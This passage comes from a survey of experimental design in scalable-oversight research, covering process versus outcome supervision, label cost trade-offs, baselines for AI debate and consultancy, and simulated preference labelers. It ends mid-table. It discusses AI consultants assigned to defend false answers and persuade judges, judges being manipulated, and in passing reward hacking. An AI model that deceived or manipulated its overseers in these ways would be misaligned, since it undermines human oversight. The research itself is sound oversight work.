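| Lightman and colleagues, large models | A program with an answer key | Screened labelers who saw the correct final answer |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | The same program, or a large reward model | The same large reward model |

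Uesato and colleagues used school-level word problems. To qualify, annotators had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 candidates did. Further checks removed some of their work, leaving 1,560 marked solutions. When the researchers used reward models to choose among a model's attempts, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with process labels and 14.8% with outcome labels.

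That small gap isn't a comparison of one kind of label with the other, because the process reward model learned from both. The annotated set was small, so the researchers started that model from the outcome reward model, which had learned from roughly 680,000 automatically graded solutions.

Without reward models, the error rates for final answers were similar, at 22.3% after imitating human-written solutions and 23.5% after training on final answers alone. But when the final answer was correct, the reasoning contained a mistake 11.4% of the time after imitation and 19.8% of the time after training on final answers. Part of that difference may come from the skill of the people who wrote the solutions.

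Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and far more labels, covering about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting the main phase. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome model 63.8%. However, the two training sets differed in more than the source of their labels, and the researchers call them "not directly comparable". The process model learned from people's labels on wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing, while the outcome model learned from about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random.

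They therefore ran a second experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the human labelers. It labeled every step of the same solutions for both arms, marking a step wrong if it put the chance of an error above 20%. One set of small models learned which steps were right, up to the first mistake. Another learned only whether the solution contained a mistake, and a third learned from the results of the program that checked final answers.

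Process supervision did best at every amount of data, followed by outcome supervision from the large model and then by outcome supervision from the answer checker. The two kinds of outcome supervision differed because of the source of their labels, since the large model could catch solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The large model also supplied the labels for process supervision, so the gap between process supervision and outcome supervision from that model comes from the protocol. This is good evidence that process supervision has an advantage of its own, although a supervisor trained on step labels may be better at judging steps than whole solutions.

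The advantage makes sense in terms of information. For a ten-step solution, "Is there a mistake?" has two possible answers and gives at most one bit, while "Where is the first mistake, if any?" has eleven and gives at most 3.5 bits. Lightman and colleagues argue that both questions take a person about the same effort, because showing that a solution is wrong means finding a mistake in it. This is reasonable when there is no answer key, but with one, outcome labels take almost no effort, so a comparison at equal effort should allow many more of them.

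Later researchers found a way to get process labels from an answer key. A model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that estimate step labels from repeated samples. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) compares one such method with outcome supervision using the same amount of human labeling, so the method requires only extra computation.

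People citing these results can easily leave out where the labels came from. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues in support of an automatic checker for arithmetic and citations in answers to financial questions. Their result is some reason to check intermediate steps, but it is weak evidence about how well a lightweight checker would do, because their labels came from screened people or from a model trained on those people's work.

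### A few expert labels or many cheap ones

Expertise costs money, so a comparison could give one arm a few expert labels and the other many cheap ones at the same total price. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on yes/no questions about language. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. A small language model produced the weak labels, and a larger model learned first from those and then from the correct ones.

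| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, which would have bought too few correct labels to learn from. A mixture worked best on a medium budget, and buying only correct labels worked best on a large one. At $257, buying nine weak labels for every correct one splits the money about evenly between the two kinds. A comparison at a single budget could therefore favor either kind, depending on the budget.

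The prices are hypothetical, and they leave out part of the cost of the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose first trained the small model that produced them on 8,000 correct labels, which at $1 each would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. This omission doesn't matter if the small model only stands in for a cheap human labeler, but a developer who wanted to build a labeler this way would have to pay for the correct labels.

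The balance also depends on the student. On a set of exam questions, 256 correct labels were enough to bring out most of the relevant knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model, but did not do so reliably for an 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. Today's models are much stronger, so the budget at which expert labels become worthwhile is probably lower on tasks like these. That may not hold for tasks at the edge of human expertise, where the student has less knowledge of the task to bring out.

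More recent work has used weak models to label preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that Tao and Li (2025) found these labels sometimes worked as well as or better than human labels for training a stronger model. The weak model had first learned from labeled examples, so here too its labels depended on earlier ones that someone had to supply.

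Suppose experts charge $10 per yes/no label and get 5% wrong, while crowd workers charge $1 and get 25% wrong. By the information formula from the first section, an expert label carries at most 0.714 bits and a crowd label at most 0.189. That is 0.07 bits per dollar for experts and 0.19 for the crowd. At these prices, crowd labels remain the better value as long as the crowd's error rate stays below about 34%.

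This assumes that the learner can pool information across many items and that errors are independent. If each item needs a correct label, the project could use a majority vote of nine crowd workers for $9. If the workers' errors are independent, the vote is wrong 4.9% of the time, about as often as one expert.

But suppose every crowd worker mislabels the same 10% of the items and gets a sixth of the others wrong. Each worker's error rate is still 25%, but the vote of nine is now wrong almost 11% of the time, and adding votes can't bring that below 10%. Only the experts can reach 5%. AI labelers may be especially prone to such shared errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as the reverse.

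### The swap test

To find out whether a protocol or its source of expertise produced a result, researchers can have each source supply labels for both protocols. This gives a two-by-two table, filled in here with invented win rates.

| | Imitating answers | Learning from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker source | 60% | 63% |
| Stronger source | 72% | 73% |

A paper that compared imitation of the weaker source with preferences from the stronger one would report a 13-point gain for preferences. In the full table, switching from imitation to preferences adds 3 points with the weaker source and 1 with the stronger. Switching to the stronger source adds 12 points with imitation and 10 with preferences. On average, the change of source accounts for 11 of the 13 points and the change of protocol for 2.

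All four numbers are worth reporting because preferences might help with one source and hurt with the other, which an average would hide. Measuring how much the protocol's effect differs between sources takes about twice as many runs per cell as measuring the effect for one source with the same precision.

The test needs a list of everyone and everything that contributed knowledge, including whoever wrote the answers, the reference solutions and the answer key. Every arm must then have each contribution in a form it can use. For example, GPT-4 can write answers for one arm and choose between them for the other. Researchers can use an answer key to grade solutions in an outcome arm and show it to the labelers in a process arm. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model could in principle do the highlighting in their protocol, so people and a model could each label in both the plain-choice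 and highlighting arms.

If the same people are good at choosing but bad at writing, the result should include that difference. Both arms should also cost the same, and the final judge should be someone who supplied no labels to either.

Sometimes a comparison can't test every protocol with every kind of labeler, because some protocols depend on a particular kind of expert. A crowd worker can't correct a legal contract, and in debate the debaters are supposed to know more than the judge. It is often still possible to test both protocols with the experts, because people who can do the harder job can usually do the easier one. For example, the lawyers who correct contracts could also spend the same number of paid hours choosing between drafts. If corrections still give a better result, the advantage comes from the protocol, at least for lawyers. If only crowd workers choose between drafts,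 the result applies to the combination of corrections and lawyers, and the cost of that combination should include the lawyers' fees.

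## Choosing baselines for debate and other oversight protocols

In debate, the AI systems are meant to know more than the judge, so researchers can't give every arm of a comparison the same expertise. They have to choose a simpler baseline, and that choice can decide the result. Other protocols for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't reliably check alone, face the same difficulty.

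### What the judge sees and does

Most experiments use questions with two possible answers, so researchers can count how often the judge picks the right one.

In direct answering, the judge reads the question and both answers and picks one without help. If the question is about a document, the researchers can hide the document or let the judge read it.

Consultancy adds an adviser, called the consultant, which is usually a stronger AI model. The researchers assign the consultant one of the two answers at random, so it defends the wrong one half the time. The consultant argues for its answer, the judge asks questions, and after a few rounds the judge decides. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

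In debate, the advisers for the two answers usually write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then respond to each other for a few rounds.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and both answers | Picks an answer |
| Direct answering with the source | The same, plus the full document | Reads the document, then picks |
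| Consultancy | The question, both answers and the case for one of them | Questions the consultant, then picks |
| Debate | The question, both answers, the case for each and the replies | Reads the exchange, sometimes asks questions, then picks |

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported debate's first clear success with human judges on a realistic task. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters, most of them from a university debate team, had the full text and could show the judge short verified quotations.

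Given enough turns, the debaters could have revealed the whole story, so the researchers made extra turns costly. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge who already gave the right answer 80%, another turn was worth taking only if it would raise that to about 83%. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the limit on text per round was the same in both arms.

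Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With samples this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. In 91% of debates, the probabilities judges gave each answer beforehand were between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would have done little better than chance.

The abstract describes debates as 68% of the length of consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0), but debaters wrote more in each round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters of argument per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, so judges of debates had 89% as much to read. The study doesn't compare how much time judges spent.

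The two arms also differed in timing. Data collection started in February 2023, but the researchers did not develop the consultancy arm until June, and the pool of debaters changed in between. They used partial controls to check whether these differences explained the result.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models and capped every transcript at 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions.

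We can't tell from either study how much of debate's advantage over an unaided judge came from the arguments, because the debaters also supplied quotations from a text that the unaided judge never saw.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

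Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. It did less well against direct answering. On the tasks with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge model did better with debate than when answering directly without the article. Judges did best when they could read the article.

On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made one judge more accurate (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to another (p = 0.1). It made the weakest judge less accurate, as well as the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. On the questions with images, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

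Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who always agrees with such a consultant is right half the time. AI judges may be especially likely to agree. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time in an experiment on stories hidden from the judge. A judge that agrees this often with a random consultant can be right at most 78% of the time, even if it disagrees only when the consultant is wrong. The researchers retrained their judge on human judgments to make the baseline tougher.

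When Kenton and colleagues let the strong model choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one on 88% of questions in the hidden-article tasks, 84% in the other text tasks and 71% in the image task. In this setup, open consultancy led to more accurate judgments than debate on the hidden-article tasks. Judges did somewhat better with consultancy when the strong model was right and much better with debate when it was wrong. So which protocol ranks higher overall depends on how often the model is right.

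In a hypothetical example, judges using consultancy are right 95% of the time when the strong model is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. With debate, they are right 85% and 50% of the time, respectively.

| How often the strong model is right | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 76% | 76% |
| 88% | 86% | 81% |

Assigning sides at random amounts to choosing the first row. That may be a sensible way to prepare for a model that has learned to mislead people, but it makes an assumption about the model, and in this example that assumption determines which protocol wins.

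Random consultancy is still used as a baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares it with debate, using 448 sessions of each in which human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies, so debate judges had slightly more practice.

### Agent score difference

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the two usual baselines, an unaided judge and a random consultant, are too weak. An unaided judge generally has less information than the judge of a debate, so beating that baseline may only show that information helps. Beating a random consultant shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time, which is worth knowing but doesn't help rank protocols or find the best one.

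Letting the AI choose its side causes a different problem. In an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, the AI picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Today's models usually tell the truth, and in a small trial on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on judge accuracy, even though the judge provides no oversight.

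They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI (the agent) defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the agent defend it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the agent defend that. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1.

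In the worked case, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.6 when it is lying. The difference in natural logarithms is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29, so lying earns the agent slightly less than telling the truth. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we call the agent, so its probabilities for the two answers add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39.

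Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions with one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. They used three stronger models as agents and tested two of them both with and without a calculator. For the results, they replaced logarithms with the Brier score, a scoring rule that avoids infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], so half the score is the extra belief that a truthful agent earned.

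| Protocol | Agent score difference | Extra belief in a truthful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate ranked first, but its lead over the unaided judge was modest. The scores imply that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% unaided and 85% after a simultaneous debate. That gap is a weak basis for ranking protocols, given 100 questions and a single judge that could already solve most of them.

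Consultancy's poor score is more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that interacting with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did far less harm. That could be right, but the consultants also had a different prompt from the other agents, which instructed them to pursue "the sole goal of convincing" the judge. An experiment that changed only the interaction would show whether it was the cause.

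### What the measure leaves unequal

Agent score difference removes the assumption about how often the AI tells the truth. The judge in the worked case always leans toward whatever the consultant says. This judge picks the right answer 50% of the time with a random consultant and 90% of the time with a consultant who is truthful on 90% of questions, but the agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases.

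The measurement still depends on how well the AI lies when told to. Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a consultant, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87% right) than when it defended the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. A measurement based on GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have made consultancy look much better at discouraging lies than it is with a skilled liar. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models imitating dishonest behavior reasonably well.

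Most of the assumptions about the judge remain. One person might spend one minute on a question unaided and assign 70% probability to the right answer, while another spends ten minutes reading a debate and assigns it 80%. The agent score differences are 0.85 and 1.39. If the first person could also have reached 80% by thinking for nine more minutes, the debate added nothing beyond the extra time.

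Access to information has the same effect. In the hidden-story experiments, an unaided judge starts near 50%, so the agent score difference is near zero. Any protocol that gives the judge useful quotations will beat that, even if its arguments are poor. Scores also depend on the judge's skill. A judge who can solve the problems alone gets a high score under any protocol that doesn't mislead them, so scores from studies with different judges aren't comparable.

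Agent score difference is a good measure of which protocol gives an AI system more reason to be truthful. To find out why one protocol does better, researchers still need baselines that give the judge the same time and information.

### Which part of a debate helps

A debate gives the judge the case for each side and each side's replies to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated the two with a baseline called double consultancy, in which two consultants defend opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both cases together. The gap between double consultancy and debate shows how much the replies contribute.

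Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. However, training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants to be more persuasive gave no such benefit, even when the judge heard both consultants. The debaters' replies to each other may therefore matter more as models become more persuasive.

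Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further in breaking debate into parts. A strong model writes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which can see the full problem and answer, then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the first copy defends its own answer and there is no critic.

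They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F-measures for spotting correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Strong model and its judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
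| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (may be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

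*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a less technical account of the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes an example of each. One program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1, so the program would accept an impossible request such as n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict. In another debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which was not in the code, and accepted the answer.

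The most useful controls remove everything after the opening statements. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees just the problem and the proposed answer. In opening-only debate, the judge also sees the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, opening-only debate worked as well as full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique therefore gave all the measurable benefit of full debate without the later statements.

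That result applies to judging finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that replies helped more during training when the judge was weak. When the first debater had one extra turn to respond, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without that turn.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate won only because it used two models. Adding a second independent consultant on code raised the judge's score by 2.1 points in one pairing, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 in the other. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't seem to explain debate's lead on code, but they did not run this control on the logic puzzles.

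The wording of the judge's instructions made a larger difference. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the consultancy baseline improved. The original prompt urged the judge to be skeptical, which made it reject many correct answers. About half of the original lead therefore came from a prompt that worked poorly for consultancy.

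Always accepting the critic's verdict would have been another easy baseline to calculate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so this baseline would have done about as well. It is OpenTrust with the critic in place of the consultant. The critics had no instructions to mislead anyone, so the experiment is good evidence that weak judges can use honest criticism, but little evidence of how they would cope with a dishonest critic.

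### Unaided people with twenty minutes

Simple forms of help, or no help at all, can be hard to beat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with human judges on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both studies, the AI model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

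In the first study, 192 people each guessed the answers to four questions, then discussed them with the model for as long as they liked. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The initial guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, accuracy was 73% for people who had read both sides and 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance, but those who had read both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time.

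In the second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and reasoning before starting. Half also received a list of things to look up, which the model had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without any AI help and scored 73%. The researchers had not assigned people to this group at random. Because the group was small and its scores varied widely, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. The AI's advice could have helped or hurt by several points without showing up in this comparison.

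Two studies show how much an unaided baseline depends on time and sources. People were right 55% of the time when they guessed immediately and 73% when they had 20 minutes and a search engine. The participants and questions differed, so the 18-point difference is only a rough guide. But if a study compared 20 minutes of AI-assisted research with an immediate guess, most of that difference could easily be mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

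*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also uses an immediate answer as the baseline. Its human judges went from 41.3% right to 57.6% after reading a debate and did not improve after consultancy. Comparing each judge's answers before and after controls for what that judge already knew. But 41.3% is worse than tossing a coin, so a second guess might have raised accuracy somewhat without any debate.

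The timing of the model's advice also matters. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. If one arm shows judges the model's answer before they start and another does not, that difference could affect the result as much as the protocols do.

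### Four baselines for a fair study

No single baseline can show both whether debate helps and why. Four together can, provided that each uses similar judges and questions.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge with equal time | The question, both answers and as many minutes as a debate takes | All the help from the AI systems, including new information |
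| Judge with equal access to sources | The same minutes, plus the documents or tools the debaters have | The benefit of having someone else find and explain the evidence |
| One-sided advice | One consultant's case, as long as a whole debate | The benefit of hearing an opponent |
| Both sides without interaction | Two cases written separately, with the same total length | The benefit of the replies |

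For the first baseline, researchers need to time the debate judges and give the unaided judges the same amount of time. An opening guess is still worth recording because it shows what people knew beforehand, but it can't replace this baseline.

The second baseline is hardest to design when the source is long. The stories that Michael and colleagues used average 27,700 characters, which takes perhaps 20 minutes to read, while the arguments in a typical debate take about three minutes. A judge given equal time could only skim the story. That comparison is fair if debate is meant to save reading time, but the choice of questions can bias it. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the text, so a skimming judge would have been at a disadvantage. Giving another group only the passages that the debaters quoted would show whether the quotations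 alone were enough.

Researchers should test one-sided advice with the consultant defending the right answer in some cases and the wrong answer in others, and report accuracy separately for each. Readers can then calculate overall accuracy for a model that is right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, as in the invented example above. If the model also chooses its own side in some cases, researchers can check whether the questions it gets wrong are harder than average, which random assignment would hide.

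The fourth baseline is the closest alternative to debate. A study that has room for only two baselines should probably include this one and the judge with equal access to sources, because beating both shows that the exchange itself is useful. A win over only a random consultant could have too many other explanations.

Researchers should also report how accurate a judge would be by always accepting the strong model's answer. Calculating this needs no extra participants, and in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies this accuracy was higher than the average for any group of people. A protocol that scores lower may still be worth using if it catches more of the model's mistakes, but its lower accuracy means judges also reject more of the model's correct answers.

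## Using simulated labelers without favouring one protocol

A study with several protocols and four baselines needs many human answers, so researchers often use simulated labelers instead. In robotics the simulated labeler is usually a script that reads the task's true reward, and in debate research it is usually a language model. Every arm of the study can then have exactly the same labeler, but the comparison can still be unfair, because that labeler may suit one arm much better than real people would.

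### Why researchers simulate, and what they lose

The first reason to use simulated labelers is the time human labeling takes. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 questions per run on their robot-arm tasks and repeated each run ten times, so testing one algorithm on one task with one kind of labeler could require 200,000 answers. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, a person would need about 267 hours to give that many.

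Scripts are also repeatable. A researcher can change one line of an algorithm and run it again, knowing that the labeler hasn't become tired or practised. Researchers also know the reward function behind a script's answers, which they can't look up in a person's head. Lee and colleagues therefore used tasks that already had a written reward function. They scored each trained agent by the true reward it earned, as a share of what an agent trained directly on that reward earned. For the robot arm, they measured how often it succeeded instead.

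A scripted labeler answers instantly, so a simulation can count answers but can't show how long a person would take to give them. The script reads numbers, whereas a person watches a clip. It also labels using the same reward function that the researchers later use to grade the agent, but people may want something that function leaves out. When a study compares forms of feedback, as Metz and colleagues did in their simulation of six types, each form needs its own script, and some scripts can assume a more capable labeler than others.

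### The scripted labeler in B-Pref

Earlier studies mostly used scripts that never err. Lee and colleagues wrote one with adjustable faults for their benchmark, B-Pref. Given two clips, it goes through four steps:

1. **Skip.** If even the better clip earned less than a certain threshold, the script discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. **Call equal.** If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, the script answers "equal", and the learner counts half a vote for each clip.
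3. **Sample a choice.** Otherwise the script picks a clip at random with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry rule, for a chosen β. Before applying the rule, it multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H − t). With γ = 1 every step counts fully. With a lower γ the early steps count less, as they might for someone who mainly remembers how the clip ended.
4. **Flip by mistake.** With probability ε, the script reverses its choice.

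When the skip and equal thresholds are used, each is a tenth of the current agent's average total reward per clip, so both rise as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues tested six settings, a perfect labeler and five that each have one fault. Two invented clips of a walking robot, each 50 steps long, illustrate what the settings do. In clip A the robot earns 0.8 per step for the first half and 0.4 for the second, a total of 30. In clip B it earns 0.4 and then 0.76, a total of 29. In this example the agent currently averages 25 per clip, so the thresholds are 2.5.

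| Setting | Difference from the perfect labeler | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A, always |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | A, 73% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A, 90% of the time |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips earn under 2.5 | A, always |
| Equal | Calls gaps under 2.5 a tie | "Equal", always |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, always |

The Myopic labeler picks B because the last 25 steps carry 93% of the weight. After weighting, A's total is 4.2 and B's is 7.3.

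β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. If the task's designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the Stoc labeler would err on this pair about once in 22,000 answers instead of once in four. Lee and colleagues adjust the thresholds because reward scales differ between tasks, but they keep β at 1 throughout, so anyone who reuses the setting should report the error rate it produces on the pairs the labeler sees.

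Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method that popularised RLHF for complex tasks. PEBBLE reuses old experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE also normally has the agent explore before the first question. Lee and colleagues added the same exploration phase to PrefPPO and used the same method of choosing questions for both algorithms.

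Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labelers, whose answers are never wrong, and PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc labelers. Setting the learner to treat every label as 95% certain, a common remedy, barely helped.

Skip and Equal produced better agents than the oracle when the task was to make a four-legged robot walk. This may be because an oracle must name a winner even when two clips are practically the same, so the reward model learns a difference that hardly exists. The oracle therefore isn't a reliable upper limit on what a labeler could achieve.

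### Close calls and constant error rates

Many protocols let software choose the questions, usually pairs on which the reward model is unsure. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing these pairs, using PEBBLE on the four-legged robot with 2,000 questions. The methods that favoured uncertain pairs drew more "equal" answers than the others and still trained better agents. But the Equal labeler marks every tie within its threshold, while a person who has to choose will often guess.

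Suppose a researcher models human error by flipping 10% of labels in every arm. If people instead follow the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, their error rate is 1 / (1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference in reward. This is 10% only when the gap is about 2.2. The table below shows how many independent answers a majority vote needs from each kind of labeler to be wrong less than 3% of the time.

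| Gap in reward | Error rate, choice rule | Error rate, constant flips | Answers needed, choice rule | Answers needed, constant flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 10% | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 27% | 10% | 15 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 10% | about 60 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 10% | about 230 | 3 |

Under the choice rule, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. With a constant flip rate, a close comparison needs no more answers than an obvious one. An arm that asks about random pairs might have an average gap near 2.2, where a 10% flip rate is about right. An arm that seeks out close calls might have an average gap of 0.5, where the same people would be wrong almost four times as often. Setting both arms to 10% therefore assumes better labelers for the second arm than for the first.

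A real learner doesn't settle pairs one at a time by majority vote, and close pairs are also informative, because evenly split answers show that two clips are about equally good. Querying uncertain pairs may therefore still help when the labelers are people, but the simulation that flips labels at a constant rate can't show by how much.

The remedy is to give both protocols the same β instead of the same error rate, and to add a small flip rate for misclicks. The B-Pref script can do this because its third and fourth steps can operate together. With β = 1, a gap of 1 and 10% flips, the labeler is wrong 32% of the time. Lee and colleagues changed one fault at a time to isolate its effect, but they note that other researchers could combine the faults.

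Noise can depend on more than the gap in reward. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) define N(τ₁, τ₂) as the probability that a labeler reverses the correct preference between clips τ₁ and τ₂. A constant flip rate is the special case in which N is the same for every pair. In their alternatives, N rises when the clips look alike, when they differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, or when the reward model predicts similar totals for both.

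They then tested RIME, a leading method for detecting and discarding wrong labels, on three simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. RIME's designers built it for random errors. Its performance dropped sharply with some kinds of feature-dependent noise, and in most settings methods with no error detection did better. On one walking task, however, RIME handled errors linked to joint forces more easily than random ones.

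So the choice of noise model can decide whether an error-filtering method beats a plain one, even at the same overall error rate. It is less clear how human labelers would compare, because some of these models are harsher than human error. The version based on predicted totals reverses every label among the pairs whose totals are closest under the reward model. A person who can't tell two clips apart is wrong about half the time, and would need a consistent bias to be wrong every time. Li and colleagues also used language models as labelers and found that the models' errors resembled feature-dependent noise, which is some evidence that errors of this general kind occur in labelers that aren't scripted.

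### Simulated results beside human ones

The most direct check on a simulation is to repeat part of it with people. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* for VOTP, a method that needs only about ten labeled pairs of clips. A pretrained video model converts every clip into a list of numbers, so clips of similar behavior get similar numbers. An algorithm then matches unlabeled clips with labeled ones and copies the preferences across, producing thousands of extra labels.

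The table shows VOTP's results with each kind of labeler. The first three rows are scores for simulated walking and hopping, where 100 is about expert level, and the next four are success rates with a robot arm.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
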